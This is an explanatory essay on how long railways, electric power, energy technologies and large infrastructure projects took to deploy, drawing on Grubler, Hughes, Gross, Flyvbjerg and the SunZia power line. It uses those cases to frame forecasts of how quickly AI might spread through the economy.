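# What large infrastructure projects show about how fast transformative technology is deployed, and what follows for AI

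## What is being timed, and why AI forecasters care

Technology deployment means bringing something that works in a laboratory or workshop into general use. This took decades for railways, electric power, telephone networks and nuclear power, but a few large programmes did it in years. Historians and economists have long studied this difference in speed. People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) now study it too, because a capable AI system may exist in a laboratory long before it changes what an economy produces. Nobody can measure that delay until it is over, so forecasters estimate it from earlier technologies.

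Their estimates differ widely. Some expect AI to spread over several decades, as electric power did, because firms, skills and rules have to change around it. Others expect it to spread within years, because software can be distributed over existing networks and AI systems can do part of the work of adoption.

Such estimates differ partly because they time different things. Electric power took forty years if we count until factories became much more productive, but two if we count only the time Thomas Edison needed to open a power station.

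### Invention, first use and spread

*Time for a Change* (Grubler, 1995) borrows three terms from the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Invention is the first demonstration that a proposed solution can work. Innovation is the first time somebody puts the solution into practice. For most of the cases here, "first commercial use" is a plainer name for this step, and it avoids confusion because "innovation" in ordinary speech also covers invention. Diffusion is the spread of the solution from its first users to most of those who will ever use it.

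Grubler's example is nuclear power in the United States. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago demonstrated a controlled fission reaction. The Shippingport reactor in Pennsylvania went into operation fifteen years later, in 1957. Reactors then took more than thirty years to reach about 20 percent of US electricity generation, and Grubler, writing in 1995, thought any further spread highly uncertain. Nuclear power therefore took some 45 years after Fermi's experiment to supply a fifth of the country's electricity, and a third of that time passed before the Shippingport reactor began operating.

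Even technologies that don't need heavy plant can spread slowly. England introduced the postage stamp in 1840, and the rest of a sample of 37 independent countries in Europe and the Americas took close to fifty years to follow. A stamp needs a printing press and a post office, which these countries could have had much sooner, so construction cannot fully explain slow spread.

These are all success stories. Grubler remarks that a realistic history of innovation would consist mostly of things that never spread. In the nineteenth century, American inventors registered over 1,000 patents for devices to stop wood-burning locomotives from throwing sparks that set fire to forests and settlements. None of the devices solved the problem, which went away when railways replaced steam engines with diesel and electric ones. Tables of diffusion times leave out technologies that nobody adopted, so forecasters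 can use them to learn how long a technology takes if it spreads, but not how likely it is to spread.

### Build time, diffusion time and productivity lag

Arguments about deployment often involve three durations that people often confuse. *Build time* is the number of years from the decision to build a project to its opening. *Diffusion time* (Δt) is the number of years a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level of use. *Productivity lag* is the number of years between a technology's first commercial use and a visible gain in output per unit of input.

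The three are easy to confuse. In the nuclear chronology, for example, the thirty-odd years after Shippingport don't match any of them.

The thirty years are not a build time, which is how long it takes to construct a single reactor. Utilities can have many reactors under construction at once, and halving the build time of each would not halve the thirty years if utilities were slow to order them.

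Δt measures the time between two fractions of a technology's *final* level, whereas the thirty years run from zero to 20 percent of all US electricity, so they are not quite a diffusion time either. If nuclear power never supplies more than 20 percent, the 10 percent mark falls at 2 percent of US electricity and the 90 percent mark at 18 percent, and Δt is the time between those two points, which is less than thirty years. If the share eventually levels off at 40 percent, the marks move to 4 and 36 percent, and a technology that looked finished is only halfway to its final level. Calculating Δt for a technology that is still spreading therefore requires guessing where it will stop.

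Deployment times don't measure productivity. A reactor that makes electricity at the same cost as a coal plant takes over part of the coal plant's market without raising output per unit of input. Large productivity gains can also come long after a technology is first adopted. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the large productivity gain from electric power in US factories to the 1920s, some four decades after the first central power stations.

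### Edison's lamp and what it needed

In the history of technology, the most influential explanation of why a working device can be so far from general use comes from Thomas Hughes. His book *Networks of Power* (1983) followed electrification in the United States, Britain and Germany from 1880 to 1930. Edison's lighting is the simplest example of his explanation.

Edison had a practical incandescent lamp in October 1879, but customers had nowhere to plug it in. *Thomas Edison's 1882 Pearl Street Generating Station* (Sulzberger, 2010) lists what Edison and his associates had to develop to make the lamp usable: a parallel circuit to suit its high-resistance filament, a generator that held its voltage constant, underground conduits with junction boxes, fuses, insulation, switches, light fixtures, and a meter to record what each customer consumed. Hardly anyone made such equipment, so Edison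 also set up companies to manufacture most of it. He described the job as producing devices "each adapted for use with every other" (quoted from Hughes's book in Political Capitalism's *Edison to Enron*).

The lamp needed a permit as well as equipment. Its conductors had to run under public streets, and in April 1881 New York's Board of Aldermen granted Edison a franchise to lay them there.

According to the Edison Papers, the scholarly edition of his documents, Edison decided in 1880 to build his first commercial system in New York's financial district. His crews started digging in September 1881, stopped for the winter when the ground froze, and resumed in late February. By late July they had laid the whole network, roughly 80,000 feet of conductors. The station on Pearl Street began service on 4 September 1882. The build therefore took about two years if timed from the decision, but only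 about one year if timed from the first trench.

On opening day the station's six dynamos could supply 7,200 lamps, but only about 400 were connected, in the premises of some 85 customers. The *New York Times*, itself a customer, reported the next morning, in an article Sulzberger reproduces, that progress had "been necessarily slow" because fire underwriters had to inspect each customer's premises and their board had only one expert. Within a year the system had grown to 513 customers and about 10,000 lamps, though the company charged nobody for current until early 1883, by which time it had committed more than half a million dollars to the district.

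### Large technical systems

Hughes generalised from cases like this one. A *large technical system* is a network of machines, firms, rules and users that works only when its parts fit together. In *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of his later book *American Genesis*, he complains that people take the car or the aeroplane for the technology, when each is one component of a much larger system. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) counts turbines and high-voltage grids as parts of an electric power system, along with utility management, university electrical engineering departments, investment banks, regulatory agencies and public opinion.

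This list is broad, and scholars have never agreed on where such a system ends. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) found no accepted definition in the literature and instead described these systems by a set of attributes: they mix social and technical elements, are large and capital-intensive, coordinate their parts towards a task, vary in form, and resist change once mature. An analyst who may count even public opinion as a component can always find an explanation for a delay. Hughes's theory is most useful when it is used to identify a particular part that delayed the others, and three of his ideas help with that.

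*System builders* are the people who make the parts fit. They may be inventors, like Edison, but as a system grows the work passes to managers and financiers. Hirsh and Sovacool, in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, describe Samuel Insull, who took over the small Chicago Edison Company in 1892, when the city had 20 competing electricity suppliers. By 1907 he had used alternating current and steam turbines to consolidate them into a virtual monopoly. From 1898 he also argued for government regulation of his own industry, on the grounds that it would legitimize utilities as monopolies, lower their cost of borrowing and protect them from takeover by city governments.

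A *reverse salient* is the lagging part that holds back the rest of a system. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview in American Heritage, Hughes said he took the phrase from a lecture on the battle of Verdun. A bulge in an otherwise even front line endangered the French, who concentrated their forces on correcting it. Edison's reverse salient was the lack of durable filaments, and nobody could develop the rest of the lighting system until he had dealt with it. Hughes found "bottleneck" too rigid a term, because a front moves unevenly along its whole length and the weak place shifts.

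The lagging part of a system changes partly because fixing one part can cause problems in another. In the late nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and fitted electric motors and lights. These changes improved the ships but also created magnetic fields that disturbed their compasses. Longer gun ranges then magnified the effect of compass errors. By the eve of the First World War, the inventor Elmer Sperry and others had introduced the gyrocompass, which relies on the earth's rotation instead of magnetism. Hughes saw in this a general pattern, in which deliberate improvements to some components cause unintended failures in others. This makes speed hard to estimate, because progress in the most advanced part of a system is a poor measure of progress in the whole, and once engineers have fixed today's lagging part, a different one may limit how fast the whole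 system advances.

The lagging part can also be a law. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had one consolidated electricity supply with a few large stations and low costs. Greater London had 65 utilities and 70 generating stations, which used 10 different frequencies and distributed current at 24 different voltages. Costs were high, and Londoners used little electricity by comparison. Hughes rejected technical explanations because British physics was strong, the engineering courses matched those in Germany and the United States, and the small stations were very well designed. He concluded that the cause was a series of Acts of Parliament, beginning in 1882, that protected the authority of parishes, vestries and counties over supply. A local government could neither regulate nor buy a network that ran past its boundary, so networks stayed small. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical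 system* (2020), a summary of the 1983 book, adds Berlin, which also had a few large stations in the centre. These three cities show that similar technology can spread in very different ways, but they are too few to estimate how many years the Acts delayed electrification in London.

Hughes uses *momentum* to mean the tendency of an established system to keep growing in the direction it already has. It arises because factories have tooled up for the system's parts, engineers have trained in its methods, and banks have lent against its physical assets. Hirsh and Sovacool trace it in American electricity, where consumption grew by 12 percent a year from 1900 to 1920 and by 7 percent a year from then until 1973. Regulators, lenders, equipment makers and universities all gained from the expansion.

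Momentum speeds the deployment of a system that has passed its early struggles and slows the deployment of whatever might replace it. Hughes thought a combination of accident, catastrophe and changed minds could deflect it. Hirsh and Sovacool argue that this happened to the American utilities after the 1960s, when power plants stopped getting more efficient, fuel prices rose, and a little-noticed 1978 law let small independent generators compete. Sovacool and colleagues warn that theories of this kind may overemphasise systems whose builders succeeded in aligning everything from above, and underemphasise conflict and failure, which is the same bias towards survivors that affects tables of diffusion times.

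### General-purpose technologies

Hughes's theory is about how things get built and joined together. It has less to say about why one technology should matter to nearly every industry while another stays in its own. Economists have a separate concept for that, the *general-purpose technology*: a technology usable across most of the economy that keeps improving and calls for further inventions around it. David and Wright take their criteria from the economists Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw, who require four features:

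- wide scope for improvement and elaboration;
- applicability across a broad range of uses;
- potential for use in a wide variety of products and processes;
- strong complementarities with existing or potential new technologies.

The last feature connects the definition to timing. A *complement* is anything else that must be built, learned or changed before a technology pays off, such as the wiring and meters for Edison's lamp. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, whom David and Wright quote, describe general-purpose technologies as opportunities for further invention rather than finished solutions. The electric motor made it worthwhile to redesign the factory, and firms benefit from cheap microchips by adding technical advances of their own. The payoff therefore depends on work by people who had no part in the original invention and can begin only once they have it.

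A general-purpose technology need not be infrastructure, which Goldsmith (2014), in *The Long-Run Evolution of Infrastructure Services*, characterises as immobile, long-lived, expensive and serving a community. Electric power is both. Lipsey and his co-authors also count lasers as a general-purpose technology, but lasers are not infrastructure. The difference matters when applying one technology's diffusion time to another, because part of the time electric power took to spread was spent digging up streets.

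David and Wright use the concept but distrust it. Lipsey and his co-authors' list runs from the waterwheel to the internet and includes the factory system and mass production. David and Wright suggest that the list may be too long for every entry to be a separate revolution. Some entries may be branches of others. They also object that theorists who generalise the idea leave out the circumstances that shaped each outcome. Still, their own paper is an early example of the reasoning AI forecasters now use. In 1999, when computers had been in offices for decades and economists were still puzzling over slow productivity growth, David and Wright looked at the history of the electric dynamo to judge what might come next, and saw signs of a faster phase ahead.

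## How long past technologies took, and how that is measured

Technologies that succeed usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. On a graph of use against time this makes an S shape. To put a number on the speed, researchers fit a mathematical curve to the S, most often the logistic curve:

f(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here f(t) is a technology's level in year t as a fraction of its final level, t0 is the year it reaches half that final level, and k is the steepness of the curve. A technology with a larger k spreads faster.

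### Fitting the curve

The diffusion time Δt follows from k. Dividing the fraction already reached by the fraction still to go, and taking the logarithm, turns the S into a straight line:

ln( f / (1 − f) ) = k(t − t0)

The ratio f/(1 − f) grows from 1/9 at the 10 percent mark to 9 at the 90 percent mark. That is a factor of 81, so Δt = ln(81)/k, or about 4.4/k.

US factories, for example, adopted electric motors slowly while their old steam plant was still worth running. The motors supplied about half of the factories' mechanical power in 1919 and about 80 percent in 1929, so the ratio of electric to other drive rose from 1 to 4 in ten years. That gives k = ln(4)/10, or about 0.14 a year, and a Δt of about 32 years. If the ratio also quadrupled in each of the two decades before 1919, it was 1/4 in 1909 and 1/16 in 1899. That puts the electric share in 1899 at about 6 percent, compared with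 a recorded figure of under 5 percent.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A curve with two unknowns can always be fitted to two data points, so the 1899 figure is the only test. The calculation also assumes that electric drive would eventually supply 100 percent of factory power. If the ceiling was 90 percent, the same two readings give a Δt of about 24 years and a share of just under 3 percent in 1899, which fits the record at least as well. This small change in the ceiling shortens the diffusion time by a quarter, and the early data are not enough to determine which ceiling is right.

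In *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures* (1990), written before *Time for a Change*, Grübler (also spelled Grubler) likewise found that the final level is the part of the fit most sensitive to the data. Britain's railway network, for example, peaked at 32,850 km in 1928. Grübler fitted several kinds of S-curve to the record up to 1912, sixteen years before the peak, and got estimates of the final length from about 31,000 to 37,000 km. When he used only the main growth period, from 1855 to 1912, the estimates ranged from about 33,000 to nearly 42,000 km. The highest came from the curve with the highest R², the usual measure of how closely a curve follows its data, although he cautions that R² values from different fitting methods are only partly comparable. A close fit to past growth therefore did not guarantee an accurate estimate of the final length.

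### Canals, railways and roads

Networks that have finished growing largely avoid this problem, because their final size is on record. Grübler collected the lengths of transport networks in several countries and calculated these diffusion times:

| Network | Δt (years) | Midpoint of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Canals, England | 84 | 1784 |
| Canals, France | 41 | 1832 |
| Canals, United States | 31 | 1835 |
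| Canals, Tsarist Russia | 114 | 1838 |
| Canals, Soviet Union | 39 | 1955 |
| Railways, United Kingdom | 57 | 1858 |
| Railways, France | 47 | 1876 |
| Railways, Germany | 57 | 1882 |
| Railways, Austria-Hungary | 52 | 1883 |
| Railways, Tsarist Russia | 37 | 1890 |
| Railways, United States | 55 | 1891 |
| Railways, Soviet Union | 44 | 1949 |
| Railways, world | 57 | 1893 |
| Surfaced roads, United States | 65 | 1946 |

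The Soviet rows cover only what the Soviet Union added to the Tsarist networks. For British railways, Grübler used the Gompertz curve, a lopsided S-curve in which growth is fastest at 37 percent of the final length instead of 50 percent. The telegraph belongs with the railway because Grübler charts the two networks growing together in the United States, as oil pipelines and roads did later.

Δt measures how long a network took to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its estimated final length, so a country that builds a bigger network may have a longer Δt even if it builds faster. In the United States, Δt rose with each new network, from 31 years for canals to 65 for surfaced roads. But the railways' estimated final length was about 75 times that of the canals, and during the years Δt covers, builders added about 7,700 km of railway a year, compared with about 180 km of canal.

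Length also measures how much infrastructure has been built, not how much it is used. A canal's full length counts from the day it opens, even if few boats use it.

Grübler got another set of times when he measured each network's share of all US transport routes instead of its own length. Surfaced roads took about 80 years by share, compared with 65 by length. The railway network kept growing until 1929, but its share peaked almost sixty years earlier, around 1870, because roads were growing faster.

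How long the car took to spread depends on which part of the system an analyst times. Grubler reports that cars replaced horses on American roads with a Δt of 12 years, and that catalytic converters later spread through the US car fleet in the same time. He attributes this to the working life of horses and cars, which is about ten to twelve years for both, so owners replaced the whole stock in roughly that time anyway. Surfaced roads took five times as long to spread.

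Average diffusion times across many technologies also depend on which cases researchers chose to study, and so do forecasts based on those averages. Grubler and his colleagues studied 117 cases of technological, economic and social change in the United States, and the mean Δt was 57.5 years. When he added cases from other published studies, bringing the total to 265, the mean fell to 41 years. The spread was about as large as the mean in both samples, and the most common values lay between 15 and 30 years. Grubler says that if researchers had documented more short-lived phenomena, such as clothing fashions, the fastest processes would probably have been the most common.

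### Counting from the laboratory

Δt leaves out the time before the 10 percent mark, which can be long. Grubler cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations in which first practical use typically came fifteen to forty years after invention. Those early years matter as much as the later ones to a policymaker deciding whether a laboratory result can help within twenty years.

Gross, Hanna and colleagues, in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, a study from 2018, therefore started counting at the first laboratory prototype. They stopped at "widespread commercialisation", which they defined as the year when the number of units in use first reached 20 percent of its peak. For power stations they used installed capacity instead of units. Where a technology was still growing, they treated its current level as the peak. They applied this to 13 technologies:

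| Technology and market | Invention | Market introduction | Widespread | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television, global | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Cash machines and cards, UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| LED lights, UK | 1992 | 2002 | not by 2016 | over 24 |
| Video recorder, UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion battery, global | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |
| Mobile phone, US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
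| Compact fluorescent bulb, UK | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 32 |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Cathode-ray television, US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine, UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar panels, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Car, US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |

The median time was 32 years. The four ways of generating electricity took a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for the nine consumer and end-use products. Gross and colleagues couldn't establish the reason from so few cases, but they suggest that electricity generation may take longer because power stations last for decades, so owners seldom need new ones, and because engineers need time to scale up the equipment. Products that replaced something people already used, as the LCD television did, took a median of 27 years, compared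 with 35.5 for products that created a new market.

Some of these totals depend heavily on the dates chosen. Solar power's total starts from the cell that Bell Laboratories made in 1954, but scientists had known of the photovoltaic effect since the 1870s, and starting there would more than double the total. Regulation accounts for part of the gas turbine's 46 years. Manufacturers sold large combined-cycle turbines in Japan and France in 1970, but Britain's first commercial one came in 1990, partly because European rules restricted the burning of gas for electricity from 1975 to 1990. Once Britain allowed them, they passed the 20 percent mark in five years. Using the Japanese or French date would move the turbine's market introduction two decades earlier.

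### The first small markets

The formative phase is the period of early trials and small markets between the laboratory and the steep part of the S-curve. In *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, Bento and Wilson (2016) timed this phase for 16 technologies, from the stationary steam engine to the compact fluorescent bulb. They counted from "first sequential commercialisation", the first sale that led to a continuing series of products, until 2.5 percent of potential users had adopted the technology. That threshold comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, who called this first group of adopters "innovators".

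The formative phase lasted 22 years on average. The shortest was 4 years, for a process that refineries use to crack heavy oil, and the longest was 85 years, for the steam engine. The average also depends on how the phase is dated. It rose to 75 years when Bento and Wilson used the earliest plausible start and the latest plausible end for each technology. In the extreme case of Danish wind power, the phase lasted 15 years if it began with the serial production of turbines in 1977, but 115 years using the widest dates, which go back to a first turbine in 1887.

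Bento and Wilson then looked for what makes the phase short. Unit size made no clear difference. The phase averaged 22 years for technologies above one megawatt and 24 for smaller ones. Three of the largest technologies (nuclear reactors, jet aircraft and the refinery process) had some of the shortest phases, which Bento and Wilson connect with military demand around the Second World War. Whether a technology could fit into existing arrangements did seem to matter. Ready substitutes, such as wind turbines that feed an existing grid, averaged 17 years, while technologies that needed new infrastructure, institutions or habits averaged 31.

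This result fits the idea that complements cause delay, and it agrees with what Gross and colleagues found for replacement products. But it is fragile. Bento and Wilson sorted the technologies by their own judgement, used a loose test of statistical significance because the sample was small, and called the result "indicative only". The slow group also has only six technologies, including the steam engine, which took 85 years. Without it, the group's average falls from 31 years to about 20, close to the 17 years for ready substitutes.

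### Where the count stops

The American car has by now had four different durations, all of them defensible:

- 12 years for cars to go from 10 to 90 percent in replacing horses (Grubler);
- 23 years from the first continuing sales in 1888 to 2.5 percent of potential users in 1911 (Bento and Wilson);
- 69 years from the first car with a combustion engine to 20 percent of the peak fleet (Gross and colleagues);
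- 82 years between the widest dates for the formative phase (Bento and Wilson).

The 69 years surprised Gross and colleagues, since Americans took to the car quickly in the early twentieth century. The figure is so high because rising population and incomes kept enlarging the fleet long after cars were common. The fleet reached 258 million household vehicles in 2014, so the 20 percent mark fell in 1954, when there were 53 million. In the mid-1990s, Grubler put the number of registered passenger cars at about 150 million. An analyst who applied the same rule then would have used a threshold of 30 million, which was passed before 1954, and reported a shorter time, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same vehicles.

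Other researchers use different end points. Gross and colleagues list definitions of widespread use ranging from 1 to 50 percent of a market. The energy historian Vaclav Smil timed how long a new fuel took to go from 5 to 25 percent of the world's energy supply. That target is much harder to reach than 20 percent of a technology's own peak, which wind power could reach while supplying only a small part of a country's electricity. Gross and colleagues think some of the disagreement over whether energy transitions can be fast comes from the lack of a common end point.

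Kramer and Haigh (2009), as summarised by Gross and colleagues, identify a different kind of milestone. New energy sources grew by roughly 25 percent a year in their first decades. Once a source supplied about 1 percent of the world's primary energy, it began adding about the same amount each year instead of the same percentage.

Suppose an energy source has just reached 1 percent of total energy use, and the total stays constant. If the source keeps growing by 25 percent a year, it reaches 10 percent in a little over ten years. If it instead keeps adding a quarter of a percentage point a year, it takes 36 years.

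A logistic curve would not predict such an early slowdown. If a new energy source follows a logistic curve that levels off at 20 percent of world energy, its growth rate at the 1 percent mark is still about 95 percent of the initial rate. So if Kramer and Haigh's pattern holds, a forecaster who fits a logistic curve to the source's first decades will overestimate its growth in the next few. The pattern is based on energy technologies, which need physical plant built on a world scale to grow, and a technology that needs little plant may not follow it.

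### Which countries and which survivors

Most of these studies measure how long a technology took to spread in places where it did well. Gross and colleagues looked at nuclear power in France, wind in Denmark and solar panels in Germany, which all adopted the technology early and on a large scale. They counted an invention wherever in the world it happened, but counted widespread use in only one favourable market. This is a reasonable way to learn how soon a technology *can* become common, but it understates how long most of the world waited.

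The same technology can take longer to deploy in one country than in another. Canals took 84 years in England, which started the canal age, and 31 in the United States, which could copy a working model. The English figure includes the time it took to develop canals as a large-scale system as well as the time it took to dig them.

Both samples are also biased towards success, like other tables of diffusion times, because Gross and colleagues chose commercial successes and Bento and Wilson chose technologies that had reached a mass market. The samples therefore cannot show whether failed technologies had unusually long or short formative phases. Bento and Wilson suspect that haste sometimes does harm, and give the example of German and Dutch wind turbines that developers scaled up too quickly in the early 1980s.

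### Whether diffusion is getting faster

In Gross and colleagues' table, most of the recent inventions have short times, such as 20 years for the LCD television, and the car has the longest. Gross and colleagues warn that their method helps to produce this pattern, so the table alone doesn't show that technologies now spread faster than they used to. If a product is still spreading, its peak so far is too low, and it therefore appears to reach 20 percent of its peak too soon. This doesn't shorten the time for the cathode-ray television, which has already peaked and disappeared from the shops.

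Another bias is that in a sample of finished successes, newer technologies will always seem to have succeeded faster, even if nothing has changed. A study published in 2018 could not have recorded more than 30 years for something invented in 1988, because a slower technology would not yet have qualified as a success. The same study could have recorded well over a century for the car.

Studies that follow a narrower stage disagree. Bento and Wilson found no clear trend towards shorter formative phases once they excluded the steam engine. They cite research on consumer goods that found the time before launch had not shortened, and other research that found sales took off sooner for products introduced after the Second World War.

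Grubler thought that individual technologies did not spread faster than in the past, other things being equal. The average rate of change in his American data still rose over the long run, and he offered two explanations. His sample contained more processes for recent periods, and people had come to use far more technologies at once, many of them short-lived. The second explanation would make an economy change faster even if every technology took as long to spread as before.

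Acceleration is easier to find by comparing countries. Those that adopt a technology later can learn from the pioneers' mistakes, and they often catch up. Grübler found that steamships reached 1 percent of merchant tonnage in the United States in 1817 and in Germany in 1852, a gap of 35 years. Steam passed 90 percent in every country in his sample between 1913 and 1929, a span of 16 years.

Even after a technology has reached nearly every country, some countries can use it far less than others. Practically every country that would have a national railway had started building one by 1900, so measured only by first arrival, railways spread through nearly the whole world in three-quarters of a century. Yet in 1925 the leading industrial countries and Russia together had 16.7 km of railway for every 10,000 inhabitants, while the rest of the world had 3.7. The ratio was still almost four to one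 in 1986, although the leading countries had by then closed parts of their networks. Countries that adopted cars later also had fewer of them per person. Grubler reports that in the mid-1990s the United States had almost 600 cars per thousand people, the United Kingdom, which took them up later, about 400, and Japan, later still, about 300.

A latecomer's short Δt can partly reflect a lower final level, because Δt runs to 90 percent of each country's own final level. A country that stops at half the pioneer's level has only half as far to go. Tsarist Russia's railways have the shortest Δt of any in Grübler's table, at 37 years, but the Russian network was also among the least dense. It never reached 90 percent of the density of Britain's or Germany's. Japan is the exception in his data. It began building railways in earnest only in the 1870s, yet its network ended up about as dense as those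 of industrial countries that had started decades earlier.

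## Why single large projects run late

The national curves for railways and roads combine thousands of projects, each of which had to be planned, financed and built. Large projects often finish years late, and they lose time at different stages for different reasons. SunZia, a wind farm and power line in the American Southwest, took twenty years, of which construction took only the last three.

### Twenty years for one power line

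SunZia combines a 3,650-megawatt wind farm in central New Mexico with a 550-mile transmission line to south-central Arizona. Its developers proposed it in 2006, according to OK Energy Today's *SunZia starts supplying power* (2026). The $11 billion project became fully operational in June 2026, as the Miami Herald's *Biggest ever US clean energy project is complete after nearly two decades* (2026) reported.

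The line had to cross federal land, so the developers needed a right-of-way from the Bureau of Land Management. According to *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich's Work to Deliver on the Promise*, a timeline from the office of a senator who supported the project, permitting began in 2009, three years after the proposal. The Department of Defense accepted the route in 2011, but by the time the Bureau finished its environmental review in June 2013, the department had withdrawn its support because the line might interfere with missile tests. The two sides settled in 2014 on condition that the developers bury five miles of the line, and the Bureau approved the line in January 2015.

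Getting the land took longer. The developers signed the right-of-way agreement in September 2016, according to WECC, which oversees the reliability of the western grid. New Mexico's utility regulator then dismissed their application because they had not specified the line's route precisely enough. In December 2020 they proposed a new route, farther from the missile range and partly along existing corridors through a wildlife refuge. The redesign needed a second federal review, which ended in May 2023.

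Finance also came late. Pattern Energy, which owns SunZia, announced in December 2023 that it had secured the $11 billion. Lenders have little reason to commit that much to a line whose route may still have to change. Crews broke ground in September 2023 and energised the line in 2025, and testing continued into 2026.

Faster construction could therefore have saved at most three of the twenty years. But SunZia is famous because it was so slow, and we can't infer from one such case how late large projects usually are.

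### How often projects overrun

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), by Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, compared the final cost of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated. After adjusting for inflation, the average overrun was 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads.

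Flyvbjerg later extended the record to more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), his book with the journalist Dan Gardner, gives these mean cost overruns:

| Type of project | Mean cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 157% |
| Nuclear power stations | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Information technology | 73% |
| Rail | 39% |
| Tunnels | 37% |
| Bridges | 26% |
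| Roads | 16% |
| Wind farms | 13% |
| Power transmission | 8% |
| Solar farms | 1% |

About 48 percent of the projects in this larger collection met their budget, but only 8.5 percent met both budget and schedule, so about four in ten kept to their budget and still finished late. For deployment speed, this matters more than the cost figures, which get most of the attention.

Power transmission has one of the smallest overruns in the table, which may seem odd after SunZia. This could be because overruns are measured against the estimate made at the decision to build, so ten years spent waiting for permits before that decision don't count.

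Some projects also go much further over budget than the average. Flyvbjerg's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) lists cost overruns of 80 percent for the Channel Tunnel, 220 percent for Boston's Big Dig and 1,400 percent for the Sydney Opera House. In the 2023 figures, 18 percent of IT projects ran more than 50 percent over budget, with a mean overrun of 447 percent. Those projects are enough to produce the whole 73 percent average for IT, so the rest must have come in slightly under budget on average.

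*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2022) describes this pattern as a power law, in which the share of projects with an overrun larger than x shrinks in proportion to x^(−α). If α is 1, doubling the overrun only halves the share of projects that exceed it. So if 10 percent of projects go over by more than 100 percent, 5 percent go over by more than 200 percent and 2.5 percent by more than 400 percent. Overruns above 400 percent would almost never happen under a bell curve. A planner who has seen twenty ordinary projects may not know how large the next overrun could be.

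### Optimism and strategic misrepresentation

Flyvbjerg offers two explanations in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). One is optimism, where planners think through the steps of their own project and give too little weight to what happened to similar ones. The other is strategic misrepresentation, where promoters knowingly understate the cost and time because honest estimates might lose them the funding.

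*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about the first of these. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum, and its members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years, although nobody on it stood to gain from a false estimate and the expert already knew how similar teams had done when he made his first guess.

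Flyvbjerg argues that optimism can't fully explain overruns on public works, because people who make honest mistakes should learn from them. But overruns stayed just as high through the 70 years for which he has comparable data.

This is weaker evidence of deception than it looks, because honest errors can also produce overruns that never shrink. Suppose a government chooses between two tunnels that would each really cost £1 billion, and each estimate is equally likely to be 20 percent too low or 20 percent too high. If the government always picks the tunnel with the lower estimate, that estimate will be too low three times out of four, and the average overrun will be about 15 percent. The overrun will persist as estimators gain experience unless their estimates become more accurate or somebody corrects for the bias from picking the lower one.

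### Reference class forecasting

Both explanations suggest distrusting a project's own plan. Reference class forecasting instead predicts a project's cost and duration from the record of similar finished projects. The forecaster chooses which projects to compare, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) reports that Britain's transport department and Treasury adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, and that this was its first use in practice.

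Suppose a city government expects a new underground line to cost £4 billion. In the British figures, half of comparable rail projects exceeded their estimates by more than 40 percent, so if the government will accept an even chance of an overrun, it should add 40 percent and budget £5.6 billion. If it will accept only a 10 percent chance, it should instead add 68 percent to the estimate, according to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013). That makes the budget £6.72 billion, which is £1.12 billion more.

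The same steps work for time, with years in place of pounds, but deciding which projects are comparable is hard. Planners nearly always believe their project is better run than average, and if they lower the uplift for that reason, they reintroduce the optimism it was meant to correct. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) advises them to make such adjustments only on objective evidence. Samples of finished projects also leave out those that were abandoned, just as tables of diffusion times leave out technologies that never spread. The seven to ten years in Kahneman's story excluded the 40 percent of teams that gave up.

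### Hirschman's hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought it was sometimes useful to underestimate a project's difficulties. His book *Development Projects Observed* (1967) drew on visits to eleven projects that the World Bank had financed. One was a paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, which depended on nearby bamboo forests. Soon after it opened, the bamboo flowered and died, as it does once in several decades. The managers found bamboo elsewhere and began research into other crops. Hirschman argued that the planners might never have built the mill if they had foreseen the problem. He used the term "hiding hand" for the way people underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ingenuity, so that the two errors can cancel out.

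If he was right, an honest schedule could slow deployment by stopping worthwhile projects before they start. *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016) tested the idea using 2,062 projects. Flyvbjerg reasoned that if ingenuity usually rescues projects, benefits should exceed their forecasts by more than costs exceed theirs. That happened in only about a fifth of the projects.

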